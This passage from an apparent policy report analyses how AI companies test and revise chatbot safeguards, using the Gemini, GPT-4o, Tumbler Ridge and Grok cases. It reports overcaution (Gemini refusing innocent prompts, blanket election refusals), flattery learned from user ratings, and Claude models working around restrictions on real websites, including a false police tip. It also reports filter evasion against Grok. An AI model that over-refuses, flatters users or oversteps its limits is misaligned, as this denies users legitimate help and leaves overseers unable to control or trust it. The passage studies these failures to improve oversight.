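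Some wrongful blocking happens when developers filter training data, before anyone types a request. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined filters that remove text from this data. One filter deletes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words, whatever the context. Earlier research found that such lists remove sex education and harmless writing by queer people. A model trained on the remaining text may answer a gay teenager's question badly rather than refuse it, so a test of refusals would not detect the problem. The developer also has to compare the quality of the answers.

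### Google's image generator in February 2024

Correcting a bias can introduce new errors if the developer tests only for the old bias. In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. Image generators had tended to show people of a single type, so Google tuned the feature to show a range. Fortune (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes received results that included pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

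Google switched off Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The tuning had failed to account for requests that should not produce a range of people, and over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some entirely innocent prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the errors mostly on a lack of thorough testing.

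A matched test for this feature would have needed at least three kinds of prompt. "Someone walking a dog" should produce a range of people, "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce what the user specified, and "a German soldier in 1943" should fit the history. In a test with only the first kind, the tuning would have looked successful. Because the excessive caution developed over time, Google would also have needed to repeat the test after launch.

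### Counterbalancing: chatbots and election questions

When a mitigation protects one right at the expense of another, a company needs a way to decide how far it may go. BSR proposes a method called counterbalancing, inspired by how human rights courts reason about competing rights. It consists of five questions about the right that the mitigation restricts:

1. **Principle.** Can the company uphold the core of the right in some other way?
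2. **Legitimacy.** Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
3. **Necessity.** Is the restriction necessary, or would other means achieve the aim?
4. **Proportionality.** Is this the least intrusive way to restrict the right?
5. **Non-discrimination.** Can the company apply the restriction without discriminating?

BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses election questions, which restricts access to information to protect political participation. In March 2024, Google limited Gemini's answers on elections "out of an abundance of caution", according to The Nightly's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on the 2024 European and American elections. Gemini answered only 2 percent of their prompts.

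BSR argued in February 2025 that chatbots might be unable to provide accurate and unbiased election information, but that voters could still find it through news outlets and search engines. This argument works well for people who read the news anyway, but is weaker for a first-time voter who turned to the chatbot because the official website was confusing. Preventing wrong answers is clearly a legitimate aim, since someone given the wrong deadline can lose their vote.

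*Necessity* depends on how well the chatbot answers, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put voters' questions to six models and rated 12 percent of the English answers outdated or wrong. A Forum AI study, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections.

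The three studies used different questions, which probably explains much of why their results differ. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. Five of the six models they tested gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters who need to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. Their 12 percent figure may understate the risk, because it excludes the further 16 percent of answers that were incomplete. The study defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead someone who follows it to miss a deadline or have their ballot rejected.

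A refusal test measures which requests a model is willing to help with, so a model can pass it and still give voters unreliable answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8 percent of the time. In de la Fuente and colleagues' study, the same model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64 percent of the English voter questions, while GPT-5.5 did so for 89 percent.

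A ban on all election questions looks unnecessary for the better models, but there is still a case for restricting answers about recently changed rules. When asked about one of these, the chatbot could say that the rule may have changed and link to the state's election office.

*Proportionality* favours the same solution. BSR suggests that a chatbot might give basic facts, such as the election date, and have tighter limits in the month of the vote, when errors do the most damage. In February 2026, Google applied a blunter restriction to some search results, replacing written AI answers to election questions with lists of links. States United found that 55.6 percent of the answers mentioned an official state election site before the change and none did afterwards. The drop to zero partly reflects how the study counted, since the lists contained more links (9.6 on average, up from 3.7) and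 some may have led to official sites. But voters no longer had any text to help them decide which link to trust.

*Non-discrimination* is the hardest question here. BSR points out that a full restriction affects all users and prevents a chatbot from favouring one candidate. In practice, restrictions have varied widely by language, with Microsoft's Copilot blocking 93 percent of English prompts about the European elections but only 23 percent of Greek ones. Answering everyone is also unequal when the answers are less reliable in some languages. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71 percent of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of Spanish ones. A rule that blocked answers in any language where fewer than 70 percent met that standard would block Spanish answers but not English ones. The developer would do better to improve the Spanish answers and, until then, show Spanish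 speakers the official page more prominently.

Google has moved in this direction. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Gemini was answering election questions again, though Google's default search still left out AI answers. By September, Gemini and Google Search had tools that draw on official voting data, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

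Counterbalancing can rule out some options. A blanket refusal fails if a safe answer with a link would protect voters equally well, and a restriction that depends on the user's language needs a justification, which Copilot's never had. The method doesn't specify how accurate an answer must be. Answers that are right 89 percent of the time are worse than the official website but probably better than a rumour, so the decision depends on where people look for information after a refusal, which none of these studies measured. BSR concludes that restricting all election content "may or may not be" necessary, and suggests consulting affected people when several solutions pass all five tests, though two careful companies could still reach different decisions.

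### Age checks and privacy

Protecting children is a legitimate aim, but an age check collects personal data from everyone it checks. Suppose a chatbot estimates age from a selfie and asks anyone who seems to be under 18 for a passport. If it wrongly estimates that 6 percent of 100,000 adults are under 18, 6,000 people have to show a passport. If one in ten of them has none, 600 adults lose access. Recent migrants and people on low incomes may be over-represented among them, and the estimate may be less accurate for some skin colours. The company should therefore test the check on adult volunteers whose age it knows, and report the results for each group.

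A chatbot company that checks users' ages should also measure how many children get through. Ofcom found that people who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X despite its age gates. When checks fail like this, adults give up their data for less protection than the company promised. A less intrusive check might use an outside service that confirms only that someone is over 18 and then deletes the picture used for the check, so that the chatbot company never learns who the person is. The company could also require the check only for features that are dangerous for children and leave homework help open to everyone.

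### How much caution is justified

Some critics hold that chatbots restrict too much. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in early 2024 that most chatbots refused more than 40 percent of its prompts on contested subjects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. Its later report, *That Violates My Policies*, found that outright refusals had become rare, though some models still argued against the view a user had asked them to present. The think tank objects to vague company rules on hate speech and disinformation, and wants companies to show that each restriction is necessary and proportionate. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly accepted this criticism. Bernard notes that both count refusals to discuss certain political topics as a fault when they measure political bias.

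Rankings of models by openness are less reliable than the general trend. The think tank gave Grok 4 a perfect score. But in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the newer Grok 4.3 refused 10 percent of political requests, the highest rate among five leading models, while GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent.

Chatbots can mislead voters by default and help people mass-produce propaganda, so Stanusch and colleagues argue that companies should block critical topics strictly and in every language unless they have another effective safeguard. Their evidence dates from 2024, and better answers with official links may now be such a safeguard for many election questions.

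The case for caution is much stronger when the harm is severe and irreversible, as with fabricated nudes. Suppose a stricter image filter setting prevents three such pictures a month but also blocks an additional 5,000 harmless edits. Many people would accept that trade-off, and the UN Guiding Principles' emphasis on severity supports that view. The trade-off looks worse if most of the 5,000 requests come from breast cancer charities that need pictures for a leaflet on self-examination.

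Companies do not always have to accept more wrongful refusals to get fewer harmful answers. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rates of the two errors had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata, a model built for India, refused 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8 and 0.16 percent. For any one classifier, however, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) advises developers to measure both kinds before they set the threshold, and to check for bias. If the filter still blocks the charities at the best available threshold, the company can keep it strict for the public, give the charities verified accounts with a more suitable setting, and have a person review disputed refusals within a day.

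## Deciding when a mitigation must be revised

A company that tests, measures and listens will always find some failures in its mitigations. For example, a few home addresses still leak, speakers of one dialect still get too many refusals, or a nurse still misses an omission. Unless someone decides beforehand which failures require action, the people who built the mitigation will decide case by case, often when a repair would delay a launch.

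A trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which the company must review a mitigation. The company may leave the mitigation unchanged after the review, but a named person has to make that decision and record the reasons.

### Four kinds of trigger

A scheduled *date* triggers a review even when nothing seems wrong. The review catches slow changes, such as new slang that a filter doesn't detect, and faults that have been there from the start.

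A *change in the product or its use* includes new model versions, languages and features, as well as changes the company did not make, such as a jump in use. Grok's image output rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post, and that increase was reason enough to review the image filter, even before anyone had counted the harmful pictures.

One trigger for revision is an *indicator crossing a limit*. The indicator might be a failure rate, a prevalence estimate or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The company should also set limits on measures of the harm a mitigation causes, such as the false positive rate for speakers of one dialect.

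A *single grave event* is one verified case of severe harm, such as an assault on someone whose address the chatbot gave out.

Some laws set triggers and deadlines. Otherwise, each company has to choose its own. The table shows one workable set for a developer, with illustrative deadlines.

| Trigger | Who must be told | Who decides | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: six months since the last full review | The mitigation's owner and the test team | The head of safety | Retest and decision within a month |
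| Change: a new model, language or feature, or a jump in use | The owner, the test team and deployers | The head of safety, who can hold back a release | Before release, or within a week if the change came from outside |
| Indicator: a count or rate crosses its limit | The owner, the analyst on duty and deployers who can act on it | The head of safety | Data check in two working days, decision in ten |
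| Grave event: one verified case of severe harm | The people at risk, a named executive, affected deployers and any authority the law names | Staff on duty for immediate protection, the executive for the rest | Protection the same day, decision within a week |

The head of safety should not report to the product team or earn a bonus for its launches. After a grave event, the company should help the people at risk first. If the chatbot has given a stalker a woman's address, she needs to know before the executives do, because she may have to leave home that evening. Staff on duty at night also need the power to switch off a feature, since the company loses only a few hours of service if they are wrong.

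The company needs a default in case nobody decides by the deadline. A sensible default is to apply the stricter setting, since otherwise delay favours whoever wants to leave things as they are. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues had a similar rule, with a one-month deadline.

A deployer can use the same four triggers but has fewer ways to respond. The hospital with the message assistant can restrict it to routine questions, return to an earlier version or switch the assistant off, but it cannot retrain the model. It should tell the supplier the same day.

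### An alarm for weekly reports

Suppose the developer of the address chatbot receives an average of 4 verified reports of leaked addresses a week. (The figures are fictional.) The count will vary by chance even if nothing changes. If reports arrive independently, the chance of exactly *k* reports in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

> P(*k*) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ *k*!

The chances of 10 or more reports in a week add up to 0.0081, so a limit of 10 produces a false alarm about once in 123 weeks, which most teams could accept.

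The same limit is slow to detect a real change. If leaks double to an average of 8 a week, the chance of 10 or more reports in any one week is 28 percent, and the chance of five weeks passing without an alarm is 19 percent. Lowering the limit to 8 would speed up detection, but the team would then get a false alarm about every 20 weeks and might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

A running sum solves much of this problem by combining several moderately bad weeks. Statisticians call it a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each week, the developer calculates:

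> S = max(0, previous S + count − 5.77)

The sum grows when a week brings more than 5.77 reports and shrinks when it brings fewer, but never falls below zero, so a run of quiet weeks cannot build up credit that hides a later rise. The number 5.77 comes from the baseline of 4 and the doubled rate of 8 that the developer wants to detect:

> (8 − 4) ÷ ln(8 ÷ 4) = 5.77

A count above this value is more likely if the average is 8 than if it is still 4. Suppose the next five weeks bring these reports:

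| Week | Reports | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.69 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.92 |

No week reached 10, so the simple limit never set off an alarm. The running sum reached 8.9, and an alarm set at 7 would have gone off in week 5. For a sum tuned to detect a doubling, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 2ʰ weeks, where *h* is the alarm level. At a level of 7 that is at least 128 weeks, so false alarms are no more frequent than with the simple limit.

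The developer should choose the size of the rise before it sees the data. To detect a rise from 4 to 6 reports a week, it would subtract 4.93 instead of 5.77. It also has to avoid several mistakes:

- Verification takes time, so the latest weeks always look better than they are. The developer should count reports by the week in which staff confirmed them, and watch the backlog separately.
- A company that runs 50 such alarms, for different harms and languages, will get a false one every few weeks even if each alarm is well tuned. It needs a quick first check that sorts out the obvious errors.
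- If the number of conversations grows by half, 6 reports a week becomes the expected count. An alarm adjusted for volume shows whether the mitigation has weakened. An unadjusted alarm shows whether more people are suffering harm, so the developer should keep both.

### Why one grave harm is enough

Statistical alarms work badly for rare events. Suppose a chatbot's failures contribute to one death a year on average. To have false alarms in fewer than one year in 50, the company would have to set the alarm to trigger at four deaths in a year. Even if the true rate doubled to two, only about one year in seven would bring four or more deaths. The company would usually wait several years for the alarm, while deaths continued at the higher rate.

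A weekly count helps to show whether the rate of harm has changed, while investigating a single verified case can show how the harm got past the mitigation and whether the same route is still open to others. If a tester can repeat the failure, the company already knows enough to block that route.

Staff should verify reports quickly, because strangers can invent them and early accounts can be wrong. They should check whether the event happened and whether the product was involved, but they do not need to prove that the product caused the harm before they add a temporary protection.

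A company that rewrites a rule after every tragedy may end up with rules that fit the last case but harm thousands of other users. The trigger should therefore oblige the company to protect people immediately and review the mitigation, but a permanent change should still have to pass the usual tests, including those for wrongful refusals.

### The dispute over risk tolerance

BSR rejects the idea that harm to human rights is acceptable below a certain limit, though setting a limit seems to imply this. It describes risk tolerance as a company's choice to accept a certain amount of risk and do little or nothing about it, often justified by offsetting, which BSR also rules out. BSR accepts that perfect mitigation is impossible, but holds that companies should take steps to address every potential harm to rights.

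NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and leaves each organisation to set its own level. Organisations may mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and the framework warns that trying to eliminate every risk can be counterproductive. But when severe harms are already occurring, it calls for development and deployment to stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

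The leading developers' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, also use thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that when a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of protection should reach another, and the developer should pause if protection cannot reach that level. They also argue that a developer should state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. A developer that states no tolerance still accepts some risk through its choice of mitigations, but outsiders cannot examine that choice. A stated tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a developer relaxes its standards.

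The address chatbot can test both positions. Its developer promised that at most 1 in 100 requests for a private address would succeed. If 5,000 people each make one such request a month, the promise allows 50 leaks a month. If use grows tenfold, it allows 500, though the harm to each person is no more acceptable. The people whose addresses leak never agreed to the limit, and they gain nothing from the product's success. A team that treats 1 in 100 as permission might also ignore an easy repair that would halve the leaks.

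But the developer cannot decide whether to release the chatbot from BSR's position alone. No chatbot has a failure rate of zero, so a developer that releases one accepts some risk to somebody. If it refuses to write down an acceptable failure rate, it will still have to apply one when it decides whether to launch, and nobody else will be able to check it.

A company that treats no level of harm as acceptable can still set priorities by severity. Suppose the developer knows of three problems and can fix only one this month. Five people in hiding have had their addresses leaked, 4,000 dialect speakers have had harmless requests refused, and 10,000 users have received the wrong opening hours for a public office. The developer should fix the leaks first, although they affect the fewest people, because a violent former partner may act on an address and the disclosure can't be undone. It should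 give each of the other two problems an owner, a repair date and a temporary measure, such as a link to the office's website.

Under this approach, the company still repairs lower-priority problems, but later. If it postpones repairing the dialect problem in favor of others at three reviews in a row, it is tolerating the problem, whatever term it uses for the delay in its policy. The company also owes a remedy to people it has already harmed, even if its failure rate was within the limit.

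Thresholds are a good way to force a company to act, and they are easier to challenge when written down. But being below a threshold is a poor reason to stop working on a known harm, so reviewers should still ask each time whether the company could reduce the harm further without damaging another right.

### What developers have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

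Commitments to update mitigations fall mainly under risk treatment, which covers mitigations and the continuous monitoring of results against preset thresholds. The median score in this category was 21 percent. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the 12 developers would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall came from failing to do what a competitor had already promised.

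Several of the weaknesses concern triggers. Every developer scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, often because thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left unclear who made the final decision. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

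The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also depend on the scorers' judgement and on the choice of aviation and nuclear power as models. Because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, a developer could score 100 percent without having any trigger for human rights harms such as fabricated nudes or discriminatory refusals.

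### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company recognised that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health or encourage them to take risks.

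The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their approval can reward flattery.

Before release, the update generally did well on the standard tests. OpenAI had also given it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. However, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

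The company chose favourable figures over its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak reason to overrule the testers, because it measured whether people liked the answers. A flattering model would probably do well on that measure, so the good result could not rule out flattery.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback from users and staff had made it clear that the model's flattery was a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A quick temporary measure followed by a full withdrawal is a good pattern for other companies, but it was possible only because OpenAI had kept the old version ready to use.

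Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials gave good results. It also promised to develop tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

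A company can turn the first promise into a trigger. For example, if two expert testers independently object to a model's behaviour, the company could stop the release until someone has written a test for their concern and run it on both versions. Otherwise, it may again let favourable figures outweigh an objection that nobody has tried to measure.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

The mitigation in the Tumbler Ridge case was OpenAI's rule for when staff should report a user to the police. In June 2025, the company's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI banned it after human reviewers examined it. The company did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that this was because the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rule required. The Decoder reports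 that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company found her second account only after the police released her name.

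#### How the rule changed

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary explained that a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. OpenAI had therefore made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

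According to the letter, OpenAI had started refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. The letter gives no date for the new criteria. If they were in force by early February, searching the accounts banned under the old rule might have led the police to her in time. A company that loosens a reporting rule should apply the new version to old cases straight away, starting with the most serious.

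The disagreement among staff in June could also have prompted a review of the rule. When a dozen people debate whether a rule leads to the right decision, their debate is evidence about the rule as well as the user. The company could keep a list of cases that reviewers nearly reported and have outside experts examine a sample every quarter.

By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a process for reviewing flagged accounts. Trained staff assess each account in context, the most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but the post describes no way to challenge a report to the police.

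#### What the courts have and have not decided

Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in the United States. In September, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported 30 new suits from witnesses. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit later that month. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

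On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for keeping them secret. Conversations about making weapons and explosives are to be withheld. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

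| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Some staff recommended telling the police and leaders overruled them | The plaintiffs | Allegation |
| ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards | The magazine *Mother Jones* | Press report |
| OpenAI was negligent | The plaintiffs | Allegation, with no ruling yet |
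| OpenAI did not justify keeping the conversations secret | The federal judge | Court finding |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. His apology does not establish that the company was negligent, and the company's later statement that it would now report the account does not prove that the police would have prevented the attack.

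According to CIVICUS LENS, the lawsuits also cite a case in which OpenAI locked its offices and called the San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. The circumstances differed, but a company could test for this kind of inconsistency by giving reviewers matched cases that differ only in who is in danger, and checking whether they report threats to employees more readily than threats to strangers.

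#### The interventions of late 2026

OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October. ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and would refuse to give teenagers practical information about weapons even when they showed no sign of violent intent. OpenAI has also worked with Moonshot, an organisation that tries to prevent violent extremism, on warnings that appear during a chat.

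These measures act earlier than a police report and are less drastic for the user, but historians and teenage hunters may lose information they have good reason to want. Ending a conversation could also cut off someone in distress, or send a dangerous person to another chatbot where nobody is watching. OpenAI should therefore measure what people do after a chat ends, as well as how many chats it ends.

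OpenAI said it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. As with hotline reports of child abuse images, the count alone does not show whether the mitigation works. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates for its reports to police.

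#### The cost to privacy

One of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success shows how seriously a report can affect the person reported. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Rijo, citing a news report, writes that the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life if the man meant what he wrote, but otherwise an innocent man was held for nearly two months.

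OpenAI makes such disclosures on its own initiative far more often than governments make emergency requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. In the following quarter, the company made more than 200 reports on its own initiative. For those reports, OpenAI's staff are the first to decide whether the danger justifies giving up a user's privacy.

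A looser rule for reporting users to the police protects more people but exposes more innocent users. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a quarter, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 6 of the 10 and 50 harmless users. Under a looser rule, it reports 8 of the 10 and 400 harmless users. The looser rule adds two attackers and 350 harmless users, or 175 harmless users for each additional attacker. Many people would accept this if the police made a careful phone call, but fewer would if armed officers broke down the door. Before the company loosens the rule in a country, it needs to know what the police there do with its reports.

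Caio Machado, a researcher at Harvard interviewed by CIVICUS LENS, would ask what evidence justifies sharing a conversation, who assesses it and how someone can challenge a mistake. He also warns that OpenAI could change its threshold again, because its pledges are voluntary and no independent body can review individual decisions.

British Columbia's independent privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI handled personal information in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province is also suing OpenAI for telling the police too little. A revised rule has to satisfy both concerns, so OpenAI should test it on past cases of both people who were dangerous and people who were only writing fiction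 or describing a fear.

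## Choosing the change and confirming that it worked

A rising count of leaked addresses can trigger a review, but the company has to find the cause of the leaks before it chooses a repair. If an engineer switched a filter off by mistake and the company spends six weeks retraining it, the leaks will continue during the retraining and after it, because the filter is still off.

### Finding the cause

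Suppose the alarm on the fictional address chatbot goes off. An investigator resends the requests that led to the confirmed leaks to the chatbot version that was live at the time, and looks up what the filter decided about each one.

| Cause | What the investigator finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The mitigation was absent | Every leak came through a new voice app that nobody had connected to the filter | Take the voice app offline until the filter covers it |
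| Someone switched it off | The filter works, but recorded no decisions on the day an engineer disabled it for a speed test | Switch it on again and add an alert for when it stops |
| Its design was poor | The filter ran but passed plain requests, because it does not recognise Spanish addresses | Retrain it, with a stricter setting for Spanish until then |
| Users evaded it | The filter catches plain answers but misses an address spelled backwards | Add a layer that checks answers in another way, and watch for new tricks |
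| It was aimed at the wrong harm | The filter blocked home addresses as promised, but the chatbot gave out workplaces and shift times | Rewrite the requirement, then build and test for it |

The investigator should first check whether the filter existed and ran, since this takes minutes and can save weeks spent redesigning it. Several causes may apply at once. Evasion and poor design also overlap, and a company has a motive to blame its users. If a trick for getting around the filter takes ten seconds and thousands of people find it within a day, the design is at fault.

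If an outsider such as a journalist found the failure first, the company should also ask why its own checks missed it and fix the test set or the monitoring. Incident databases may show whether a similar product has already failed in the same way.

### The range of responses

The times below are rough, and assume that someone on duty has the power to act.

| Response | Time needed | Can the company reverse it? | Main side effects |
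|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a threshold or instruction | Hours to days | Easily | More wrongful refusals, or new gaps elsewhere |
| Add a layer, such as a second filter or human review | Days to weeks | Easily, if the old layers stay | Slower answers, and more private material for staff to read |
| Restrict a feature or a group of users | Hours | Easily | Innocent users lose the feature, and some groups may lose it more often |
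| Pause a feature | Minutes to hours | Easily, if it has set conditions for restarting | Everyone loses the feature, including people who depend on it |
| Withdraw a product | Days, or months if deployers rely on it | With difficulty | Deployers' services break, and users may move to a less safe product |
| Remedy the harm | The same day for first steps, perhaps years in full | Rarely, and it should not want to | Contact may distress victims who did not know about the harm |

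A company often needs one response that works within hours and another that lasts, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

Unlike most of these measures, the harm victims suffer while the company hesitates cannot be undone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, an average of roughly 270,000 a day. Anyone choosing between a pause and a slower repair should compare what would be lost in a day without the feature with the harm of another day with it.

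Withdrawing a product is the right choice when no version of it can meet the requirement. An app built to undress people in photographs has no safe version, and an EU ban on such "nudification" apps took effect in December 2026.

Changing the product does not help a woman whose fabricated nude is already circulating. The commentary to Principle 25 of the UN Guiding Principles lists apologies, compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the harm will not recur among the possible remedies. The company could delete the picture from its own services, give other platforms a digital fingerprint of it so they can block copies, preserve the records for the police and pay for her legal help. It should ask her what she needs before deciding what to do.

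### A pause at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune describes one case from July, in which a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic chose the pause even though it judged the overall impact minimal.

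This pause was easy to reverse, took nothing away from customers, and prevents further accidents of this kind during evaluations while the company looks for the cause. But it doesn't change the model's tendency to work around restrictions, and some of the actions had happened during internal use, outside evaluations. The Philadelphia police complained that it had taken two months to detect and report the false tip, and even an instant pause can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the problem.

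The suspension may also make the evaluations less informative, because an agent without internet access can only work on imitation websites, which it may recognise as a test. Anthropic therefore needs conditions for restoring access. For example, it could require that the model stop at the restriction in each of 600 varied trials on imitation sites. It could then restore access to a few real sites, with a person approving every form before the model submits it.

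### The Grok case: four repairs in January

xAI launched its image-editing feature on X on 29 December 2025. Users could select "Edit image with Grok" on any picture they came across, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Four days earlier, Grok had already produced sexualised images of minors in response to prompts that got past its filters. A company with the triggers described earlier would have held back the launch until it understood that failure.

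On or around 4 January, xAI says, it made the first repair by adding filters against requests for sexualised images of minors, but these filters did not protect adults.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This ended anonymous use of the feature on X, which may deter people who fear being traced. But whether a user pays has little to do with whether the person in the picture has consented. The limit was also easy to avoid, because the separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day. That weekend Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok altogether.

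X announced the technical block on 14 January, in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X would also "geoblock" the generation of such pictures through the Grok account and "Grok in X", the chatbot built into the platform, in places where they are illegal. A geoblock normally depends on where the user is, but the harm falls on the person in the picture, so someone in a country without such a law could still generate a picture like this of a woman who lives in Amsterdam.

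Neither part of the statement mentioned Grok's own app or website. In a letter to opponents in a Dutch lawsuit, xAI's lawyers later described a fourth repair on 20 January, which strengthened the safeguards against nude images and edits of existing pictures. They said the measures covered Grok in X and the website. PPC Land notes that the court record is less clear about the app.

### What outside testers found

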